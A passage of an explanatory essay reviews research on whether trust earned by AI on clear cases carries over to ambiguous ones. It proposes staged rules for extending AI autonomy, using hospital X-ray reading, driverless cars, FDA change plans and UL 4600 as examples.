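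This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Only about 16 people saw successes, and the gap reflects their trust after the demonstration, not how much the demonstration changed it. People probably trusted the car less with a busy roundabout from the start, so a large gap could remain even if an easy success had raised their trust in both situations.

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found even less carry-over. In virtual reality, 26 people spent three minutes on a spaceship with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on command. They then moved to a warehouse, where they rated their trust in the same robot on ten new tasks and chose which ones to give it. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse. The median trust rating, out of 5, was 3.4 for people who had seen the robot work and 3.3 for those who hadn't, a difference that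 could easily be due to chance. The exception was fixing broken equipment, where the ratings were 3.5 and 2. This task was nearly the same as the spaceship repairs, and only people who had been on the spaceship knew that the robot had a welder.

Law and colleagues then gave 29 more people a faulty robot, which misunderstood an instruction, reported a damaged tube as undamaged and got its welder stuck. These participants trusted the robot in the warehouse about as much as the other groups had, and trusted it with repairs more than people did who had never seen it repair anything.

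In a third study, Law and colleagues showed 52 people videos of the robot doing some tasks and asked how much they trusted it with others. They tested whether people would trust the robot more with tasks they considered similar to the ones they had watched, or about equally with any task in the same warehouse. Overall, similarity made no clear difference. Twelve people trusted the robot more with tasks that seemed more similar, 23 trusted it less with them, and 17 showed no relation. The researchers conclude that trust transfer depends solely on the individual. That conclusion is too strong, because they analyzed only four pairs of tasks per person, and chance alone could produce all three patterns with so few. The first two studies were also small enough to miss a modest effect.

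In a more recent study, *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent in real-world use that can search files, run commands and send messages. The students rated their trust in it between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 on four of the tasks, but 3.10 on the other, in which it emailed a professor without showing them the message first. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task. One student thought the agent should have stopped for a review even though they had told it to send the email.

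These students didn't treat success at finding files as a reason to let the agent send email. But they rated the agent after each task, so the low score for email partly reflects what it had just done, and they thought it had done that task less well than the others. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a belief in an agent's competence from one task to another but still decide separately how much freedom to give it on each one. If so, a person could overestimate an AI's accuracy on ambiguous cases and still insist on approving its decisions.

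### Evidence that trust carries over

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 Americans to do three tasks with ten questions each. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on planning a day trip and 90 percent on questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants. After each question, participants saw the right answer, then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

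People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, before they had seen the AI do it. The link remained after the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as a tendency to give AI high estimates on everything. The AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimates on the next, but it didn't improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for people's own impressions.

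People adjusted their estimates when they carried them over, raising them by about 7 to 9 points more for trips and pictures than for grammar. Personality also mattered a lot, as Law and colleagues would expect. One extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If AI abilities on the two tasks varied equally and had a correlation of 0.3, people would be right to raise their estimate of an AI's ability on one task by about 3 points for every 10 points it gained on the other. Carry-over was a mistake in this experiment only because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy on each task in advance, which participants couldn't have known.

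The carry-over would also have had a limited effect on what people did. Someone who finished one task with an estimate of 90 instead of 50 would start the next with an estimate about 12 points higher. By the researchers' estimates, that would raise the chance of letting the AI answer from 50 percent to roughly 55 percent.

Even a small error is worrying because people corrected it slowly. After each answer, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the evidence justified. Suppose someone's estimate starts 12 points too high, and ten answers are enough evidence to remove half of that error. At the rate Biswas and colleagues measured, the person would remove only about 3 points, leaving the estimate about 9 points too high.

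*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Keller and Rice (2010) found something similar in a simulated flight task, where people monitored several gauges with the help of separate automated aids. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated the unreliable one beside it, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust. This made people too suspicious of the good aid, but the same habit could make a radiologist trust software too much on ambiguous X-rays when it is good only at clear ones.

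People do make some distinctions, however. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), by Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 400 people played an online game with a simulated drone, which they could let act alone or spend points to control. After watching it search for targets, they had to decide whether to trust it with mapping and firefighting, without seeing any results. Their choices depended on both their overall trust and their separate impressions of how capable the drone was and what it was trying to do, such as whether it favored risky actions.

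The distinction between ability and aims should matter most where the rule is ambiguous. A weapon that always recognizes tanks has shown ability. But whether it should attack a bridge used by both an army and a town depends partly on how it weighs military advantage against harm to civilians, which its record with tanks doesn't show. People who distinguish ability from aims, as Xie and colleagues' participants seemed to, therefore have a reason not to trust the weapon with the bridge on the basis of that record.

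### The warning that easy mistakes give

Success and failure affect trust by different amounts. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people 150 pictures and later asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, they chose an answer, got a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time.

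| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it saved people from a mistake and by 1.2 when they already had the right answer, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's *d* = 0.53). People nearly always have the right answer already on a clear case, so each success there should raise trust relatively little.

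But one wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as three or four right ones raised it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that an aid's failures affected people's trust, and how carefully they checked its advice, more than its successes did. An AI that handles only clear cases will rarely fail, so its users' trust will often rise a little and almost never drop sharply.

The kind of mistake also affects trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. Some aids made mistakes only on difficult trials, while others also made obvious mistakes on easy ones. People whose aids made mistakes on easy trials trusted them less and disagreed with them more on the difficult trials too. They also did worse overall because they rejected helpful advice.

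This experiment comes closest to the situation that staging creates, because an aid that fails only on difficult trials resembles an AI with a perfect record on clear cases. People relied more on that aid when the trials were difficult, and this was the right choice because the aid was good enough to improve their results. Relying on a worse aid in the same way would have hurt their results, and they would have seen no mistakes on easy trials that could have made them more cautious.

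In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found a similar imbalance with chatbots. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants guessed how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their guess. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't change it.

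Vafa and colleagues used these judgments to train a program that predicts when people will change their minds. The predicted chance was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, people would probably change their view of whether a model could answer a hard chemistry question if they saw it get a basic question about color wrong, but would be unlikely to if it answered correctly.

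That seems to count against the fear that easy successes make people trust AI. But participants saw only one answer before they revised each guess, whereas a radiologist might see thousands. Years without a mistake might surprise people enough to increase their trust, even if one correct answer to an easy question doesn't.

Vafa and colleagues also simulated people using eight language models on questions where they expected the models to succeed. When mistakes did little harm, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best. When people needed to be 99 percent sure before using a model, it matched them worst, although the scores were very close (0.379, against 0.392 for the best). The researchers think that larger models can create false confidence. The models are old and the users were simulated, so the ranking shouldn't carry much weight today, but the kind of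 mistake may well persist. For example, one model correctly tracked which positions three friends were playing in a soccer match, then failed at an almost identical puzzle. People had expected it to solve the second puzzle because a person who can solve the first can also solve the second.

### Do users of coding agents give them more freedom over time?

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and changes software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. In 2026, Anthropic studied how their use of this option changed with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by the time they had completed 750 sessions. The longest periods of independent work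 also grew, to over 40 minutes for the top users, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

The company calls this "a steady accumulation of trust" in a text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its evidence is that independent working time grew smoothly and didn't jump whenever a better model came out. But it acknowledges that some users may have adjusted the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who disliked the tool would also have been less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

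Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. This could mean they watch it closely and know when to step in. Or it may follow from the change in settings, because someone who reviews every action before it runs can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Either way, these users haven't stopped paying attention. Anthropic thinks people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, which would be distrust in Lee and See's sense.

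The figures on automatic approval combine all interactive use of Claude Code, so they don't show whether success on one kind of task led people to give the agent more autonomy on another. A user might let it fix typos without approval but check every change to a payment system. Digital Watch reports that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks, which suggests that some of them do distinguish between tasks.

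Full automatic approval covers routine and ambiguous actions alike. A programmer who turns it on because several hundred routine edits went well also stops approving the rare action she would have wanted to think about, such as deleting a folder that may still be in use. She then relies on the agent in ambiguous cases even if she doesn't trust it with them, and she has to notice a problem in time to interrupt. Such habits could affect a lot of work, since Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

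### When nobody learns the right answer

None of this research directly tests whether success on clear cases makes people trust AI on ambiguous ones. Soh and colleagues varied how hard and how similar the tasks were, and Biswas and colleagues varied how often the AI was right. A hard task isn't necessarily ambiguous. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head is hard, but there is only one correct answer.

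Most participants in these experiments were also students or people recruited online, with at most a few dollars at stake. Professionals might do better, since an experienced radiologist knows which X-rays tend to mislead people. But Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. High stakes don't guarantee caution either, as some drivers trusted their lives to Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

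A more serious limitation is that people in these experiments usually found out at once whether the machine was right. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. Trust matched the aid's performance fairly well, presumably because people learned the result after every trial. Biswas and colleagues also showed participants the right answer each time, but participants still corrected their estimates only half as fast as they should have.

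People often learn the right answer to an ambiguous case late or never. In the imaginary hospital, AI makes 4 errors on 800 clear X-rays and 40 on 200 ambiguous ones. Suppose the radiologists eventually learn the truth about every clear X-ray but only one in ten of the ambiguous ones. They will find about 8 errors in 820 X-rays, or 1 percent, when the true rate over all 1,000 is 4.4 percent. If they count the ambiguous X-rays separately, they will find about 4 errors in 20. That matches the true rate of 20 percent, but from so few cases they could only conclude that the rate is plausibly between 6 and 44 percent.

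When a rule is ambiguous, there may never be an answer that shows whether a decision was right. A librarian who uses software to decide which novels depict a sex act can only compare its decisions with her own opinion. If she starts out trusting the software and accepts its list without reading the books, she will never find a disagreement, and she could easily take that as further evidence that the software works.

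Trust probably does carry over from clear cases to ambiguous ones, but only modestly for most people and much more for some. Biswas and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they scripted the AI's accuracy and recorded real choices. Soh and colleagues' results suggest less carry-over from easy tasks to hard ones, though their sample was very small. A modest amount of misplaced trust would do little harm if experience soon corrected it, so the case for worrying about staging rests more on the lack of such correction than on a large jump in trust. That part of the argument is an inference, because these experiments didn't follow people through months of decisions without feedback.

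A direct test would not be very difficult to run. Researchers could let one group of radiologists watch an AI read hundreds of clear X-rays correctly, while another group saw none of its work. Both groups would then read the same ambiguous X-rays with the AI's advice, some of it wrong, without being told the answers. The ambiguous X-rays could come from patients whose later biopsies had settled the diagnosis. If the first group accepted more of the wrong advice, success on clear cases would be the likely cause.

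## How can autonomy be extended without unearned trust?

An institution can't easily control how much its staff trust an AI, but it can write down in advance what evidence would justify giving the AI more autonomy. Suppose the imaginary hospital lets AI report clear X-rays by itself, and now wants it to report X-rays with old scars too, which radiologists often disagree about. A sound rule would have six parts: a written boundary, a way to detect cases outside it, a safe fallback, fresh evidence from the new group of cases, separate results for clear and ambiguous cases, and a stated trigger for taking the autonomy back.

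### What belongs in the rule

The boundary should define which cases the AI may decide, using terms an outsider could check, such as "chest X-rays of adults, from these two machines, with no abnormality except healed scars." The term "routine X-rays" would be too vague, because anyone who wanted to give the AI more work could gradually count more X-rays as routine.

The hospital then needs a way to notice X-rays outside the boundary. The AI's confidence isn't enough, because a system can be very confident about an unfamiliar case. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used skin-cancer software with a second score for how closely a picture resembles the software's training data. One picture scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for resemblance. The hospital could refer every case with a low second score to a doctor. It could test this method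 by mixing in X-rays of newborns and counting how many the software fails to refer.

Someone has to be ready to take the cases the AI refers. In San Francisco's blackout, a fallback that worked for one driverless car failed for a thousand, so the hospital should plan for a day when the software refers every case. This spare capacity may be the most expensive part of the rule, because the hospital has to pay radiologists to be available for work the AI was supposed to do.

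Extending the AI's autonomy to X-rays with old scars requires evidence from those X-rays, however good its record is on clear ones. Utah already asks for separate evidence for each group of medicines. The evidence should also come from the version of the software that will be used.

When the hospital reports the results, it should give separate error rates for clear and ambiguous X-rays. Someone other than the software's maker should sort the X-rays into these two groups before anyone sees the AI's answers. Otherwise people will be tempted to decide afterward that every X-ray the AI got wrong was ambiguous.

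The trigger for withdrawing autonomy should be a number. For example, a radiologist could reread every X-ray with old scars that the AI reports, and the hospital could take these cases back if the AI got three or more wrong in any batch of 100. With a true error rate of 1 percent, chance alone would set off the trigger in about 8 percent of batches. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the trigger would go off in 88 percent of them. Without a number, people who have come to rely on the AI can explain away each error. The hospital can withdraw autonomy only where the AI failed, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. But it needs enough radiologists to take the work back. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor and retire models in practice.

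### Letting the AI decide while people act

The hospital can collect much of its evidence before it extends the AI's autonomy. In shadow operation, which medical researchers call a silent trial, the AI decides each case, but people act on their own decisions, usually without seeing the AI's. This can reveal problems that tests on old data miss. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes software for predicting a kidney blockage in infants that did worse in a silent trial than on earlier data. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format all differed between the two. How much a silent trial proves depends on how carefully researchers run it, and *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation and no clear guidelines.

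Shadow operation, in which an AI's decisions are recorded but not acted on, works well when acting on them wouldn't have changed the evidence. An X-ray, for example, looks the same whoever reads it. Similarly, a Patriot battery that can't fire could still be used to count how often its computer labels a friendly jet as a missile.

Testing an AI by recording what it would have done while a human acts works much less well when the AI's action would have changed what happened next. Suppose sepsis software would have ordered antibiotics at noon, but the doctor waited until four o'clock and the patient died. Nobody can tell from the record whether the earlier dose would have saved the patient. In driving, every action changes the next situation. If the software would have steered slightly left while the human driver went straight, the next camera image still comes from the human's path, so the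 software never has to recover from its own mistake.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, found that models that plan well from positions a human driver has reached can still fail often when they drive by themselves. On a standard test of such plans, four research models planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully. When the same models drove by themselves in simulators built from recordings of real roads, they passed only 9 to 68 percent of turns, under a more lenient standard. Rotating the car by just 4 degrees as it entered a junction made models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, though only when the error pointed to one side. The percentages for these research models don't describe Waymo's cars, but the same weakness would affect any company that relied on shadow driving alone.

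Tests on recorded driving are still useful for comparing systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' scores on a modern test of this kind with their scores when driving by themselves in a simulator, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. One cautious model fell from third place to fifth because it drove too slowly. But even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best model was good enough to drive alone.

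Shadow operation also misses errors when nobody checks what the right answer was. If the radiologist and the AI both call an X-ray normal, nobody orders the scan that might prove them wrong. Joshi and colleagues discuss software that looks for heart disease in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only patients whose doctors also ordered an ultrasound have a confirmed diagnosis.

If the AI's actions would change the outcome, the hospital needs another step after shadow operation. It could run a small trial in which the AI acts under close supervision, ideally with patients assigned to it at random. Such trials are expensive, and they expose some patients to an AI that may not be ready.

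### How many cases are enough?

The figures below show how many cases the AI would need to get right to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below a given limit. They come from the exact formula that the rule of three approximates. The last column is for a hospital that reads 100 X-rays a day, of which one in 200 is ambiguous.

| Limit on the error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Time to collect the error-free cases |
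|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | About 4 months |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | About 20 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 16 years |

The wait is long because only ambiguous cases count. The trigger for withdrawing autonomy would be slow for the same reason, since a batch of 100 ambiguous X-rays would take more than six months to arrive. The hospital might therefore want a second trigger, such as a single missed cancer.

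Several hospitals could pool their ambiguous cases, or test the AI on old ones whose answers they now know. Either would be much faster. But pooled results have to come from the same version of the software, and old X-rays may come from machines that hospitals no longer use.

Requiring a run with no errors also keeps out good systems. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a mistake only 22 percent of the time. Letting the company try again until it passes would be worse. An AI that gets 1 percent of cases wrong has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 attempts. The hospital should decide beforehand how many cases to test and how many errors to accept, and it should count every attempt.

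### When experts dispute the right answer

These sample sizes apply only if someone knows the right answer to each case. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses ways to set a standard when specialists disagree, including expert consensus, additional laboratory tests and patients' later outcomes.

A panel of experts is usually the quickest. Three specialists reading 299 cases would make 897 readings and then have to meet about the cases they disagreed on. The panel can also be wrong, which is a bigger drawback. If it got 5 percent of the cases wrong, a perfect AI would appear to make about 15 errors in 299, so it would almost never pass a test for an error rate below 1 percent. An AI that shared the panel's mistakes would look better than it was. This is a danger with skin cancer, because experienced dermatologists also misjudged many of the images that neural networks got wrong.

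Later outcomes are better evidence of what was wrong with a patient, but they take time. If a cancer takes two years to become obvious, the 20-month test takes nearly four years, and by then the company will probably have replaced the software. Treatment can also obscure the diagnosis, because a patient who got antibiotics and recovered may or may not have had sepsis.

If people dispute the rule itself, as with the library books in Iowa, the decision should stay with whoever has the authority to make it. The drawback is that people keep doing the work, perhaps less consistently than AI would. They could instead write a more precise rule and test whether the AI follows it, but they would first have to agree on one.

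### UL 4600 and the FDA's change control plans

Some of the six parts already appear in standards and regulations. Underwriters Laboratories, a nonprofit standards organization, worked with Philip Koopman to develop UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It contains criteria for judging a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

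Under UL 4600, the safety case has to cover what happens when a car leaves its operational design domain, and whether data from the road still support the argument's assumptions. But the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't cover road testing. The 2023 edition describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient." The company and its assessors have to decide how much evidence would justify letting the car drive on a new kind of road.

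The FDA's predetermined change control plans require more specific tests but allow a narrower range of changes. A company normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA authorizes a plan describing the changes and the tests they must pass, the company can make them without asking again. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), recommends that companies promise to record any failure they can't resolve and to drop the change.

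A company can't use a plan to change a device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company has software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and trains it to recognize collapsed lungs equally well. The company would still need new permission, because its plan didn't cover collapsed lungs. Removing the doctor would presumably also change the intended use, so a company couldn't turn advisory software into autonomous software through a plan. But if software like ChestLink were allowed to report X-rays by itself at a lower level of confidence, it would decide more cases alone, and its intended use might stay the same on paper.

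The law behind these plans also limits the gradual drift that can happen when the FDA clears devices because they resemble earlier ones. If a company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must use the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

| Part of the rule | UL 4600 | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Written boundary | Required | Required, as the intended use and a list of planned changes |
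| Detection of cases outside it | The safety case must address this | Not a specific requirement |
| Safe fallback | The safety case must address this | Guidance asks about returning to an earlier version, not about individual cases |
| Fresh evidence | Required, but with no set test or pass mark | Required for each change, with a pass mark set in advance |
| Separate results for clear and ambiguous cases | Not required | Guidance asks about challenging cases and high-risk groups |
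| Trigger for withdrawal | Monitoring required, but with no set trigger | Guidance asks about monitoring and criteria for undoing an update |

Neither requires companies to report their results on ambiguous cases separately, though such a requirement would be easy to add. The FDA already asks how companies will allow for disagreement among the clinicians who set the standard, so some companies must have the data.

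### Can designers correct people's trust?

Good evidence won't help much if users still misjudge the AI. Researchers have tried giving them more information about each answer, but the benefits have mostly been modest.

One common idea is to display the AI's confidence. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave people forecasts of rain and of whether borrowers would repay their loans. Accurate probabilities alone didn't make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely, but it helped to adjust the numbers for the way people misjudge probabilities, for example by displaying 90 percent when the real chance was 80. People reported the same level of trust either way. A hospital could hardly use this method, because its screens would show false numbers.

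Showing people the AI's record may do harm. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong, whereas seeing the AI's confidence helped them tell good advice from bad. The most direct remedy for trust transfer would be to show people separate accuracy figures for clear and ambiguous cases, but none of the experiments described here did this.

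Warnings have had weak effects. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 British adults to rate the skin-cancer software's answers on 15 pictures, after introductions that differed in how much they revealed. People who learned that slight blurring or rotation could change the software's answers rated them somewhat differently from those told the least, but only on some measures. Participants' trust showed no sign of becoming more accurate over the 15 pictures. They never found out which answers were right, which fits the idea that people can't correct their trust without feedback, but 15 pictures is a very short test.

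Explanations help people correct an AI's mistakes on some tasks but not others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people AI answers of which 40 percent were wrong. On logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, people corrected 47.5 percent of the wrong answers when they saw an AI explanation, compared with 27.5 percent when they saw only the answer. On visual puzzles, people who saw AI explanations corrected 16.2 percent. People who saw probabilities instead of explanations corrected 37.5 percent, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

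*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that was explained and broken down by type of input. With this advice, people rightly followed or rightly overruled the AI in 66.9 percent of cases, compared with 61.8 percent when they got a single overall recommendation. But the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, the kind of case a hospital would refer to a person. People who saw the AI's two best guesses adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. A hospital that refers an ambiguous X-ray should therefore probably hide the AI's guess until the radiologist has recorded her own. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are less likely to rely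 too much on AI if they commit to an answer first.

An institution could also set a rule for when the AI decides, instead of asking people to judge it case by case. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and people had decided the rest. The answers would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent when people saw the AI's probabilities and made every choice themselves. This is staging by ambiguity on a small scale, but they calculated it afterward from the same people's answers, so the rule still needs testing on new data.

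### Delay, competition and war

Critics can object that requiring separate proof for every step delays real benefits. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. If a regulator held back ten million miles of equally safe driving to wait for more evidence, about 30 more injury crashes would happen. These crashes are easy to overlook because nobody can point to a particular one that a robotaxi would have prevented. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) suggests drawing public attention to serious accidents that wouldn't have happened with a robotaxi.

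This argument relies on Waymo's figures from roads where its cars already drive, but the test is meant to measure the benefit on the next kind of road. In the imaginary hospital, suppose the AI would misread 10 percent of ambiguous X-rays and the radiologists 15 percent. Waiting for 299 cases would then lead to about 15 extra errors. If the AI would misread 20 percent, the same wait would prevent about 15. The AI would go on reading the clear X-rays during the wait, so the hospital would keep most of the savings.

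The objection is much stronger against a badly chosen limit. Demanding an error rate below 0.1 percent when radiologists get 15 percent wrong could keep an AI that reads scans better than they do out of use for 16 years. The AI should have to do better than the people it would replace, with a stricter limit only where its mistakes would be worse than theirs. Too much testing doesn't seem to be a problem in medicine at the moment, either. HealthDay (2026) reported that researchers had found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized.

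Competition is a harder problem. A company that waits for 299 ambiguous cases may lose customers to one that doesn't. A regulator can remove much of this pressure by holding every company to the same rule, but nobody can impose such a rule on rival countries.

The pressure is greater still in war, because an army under attack will not wait 20 months for enough ambiguous targets. The Pentagon can already waive its senior review in an emergency, and the draft treaty no longer includes the limit on targets.

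However, an army that skips the evidence can lose the use of its weapon, as happened with Patriot in 2003. Some parts of the rule also take little time, such as writing down the boundary, recording what the weapon attacks and stating what would make commanders switch it off. In an emergency, an army could accept fewer test cases but keep these parts and set an end date for the exception, though a government that expects to lose a war might ignore even these requirements.
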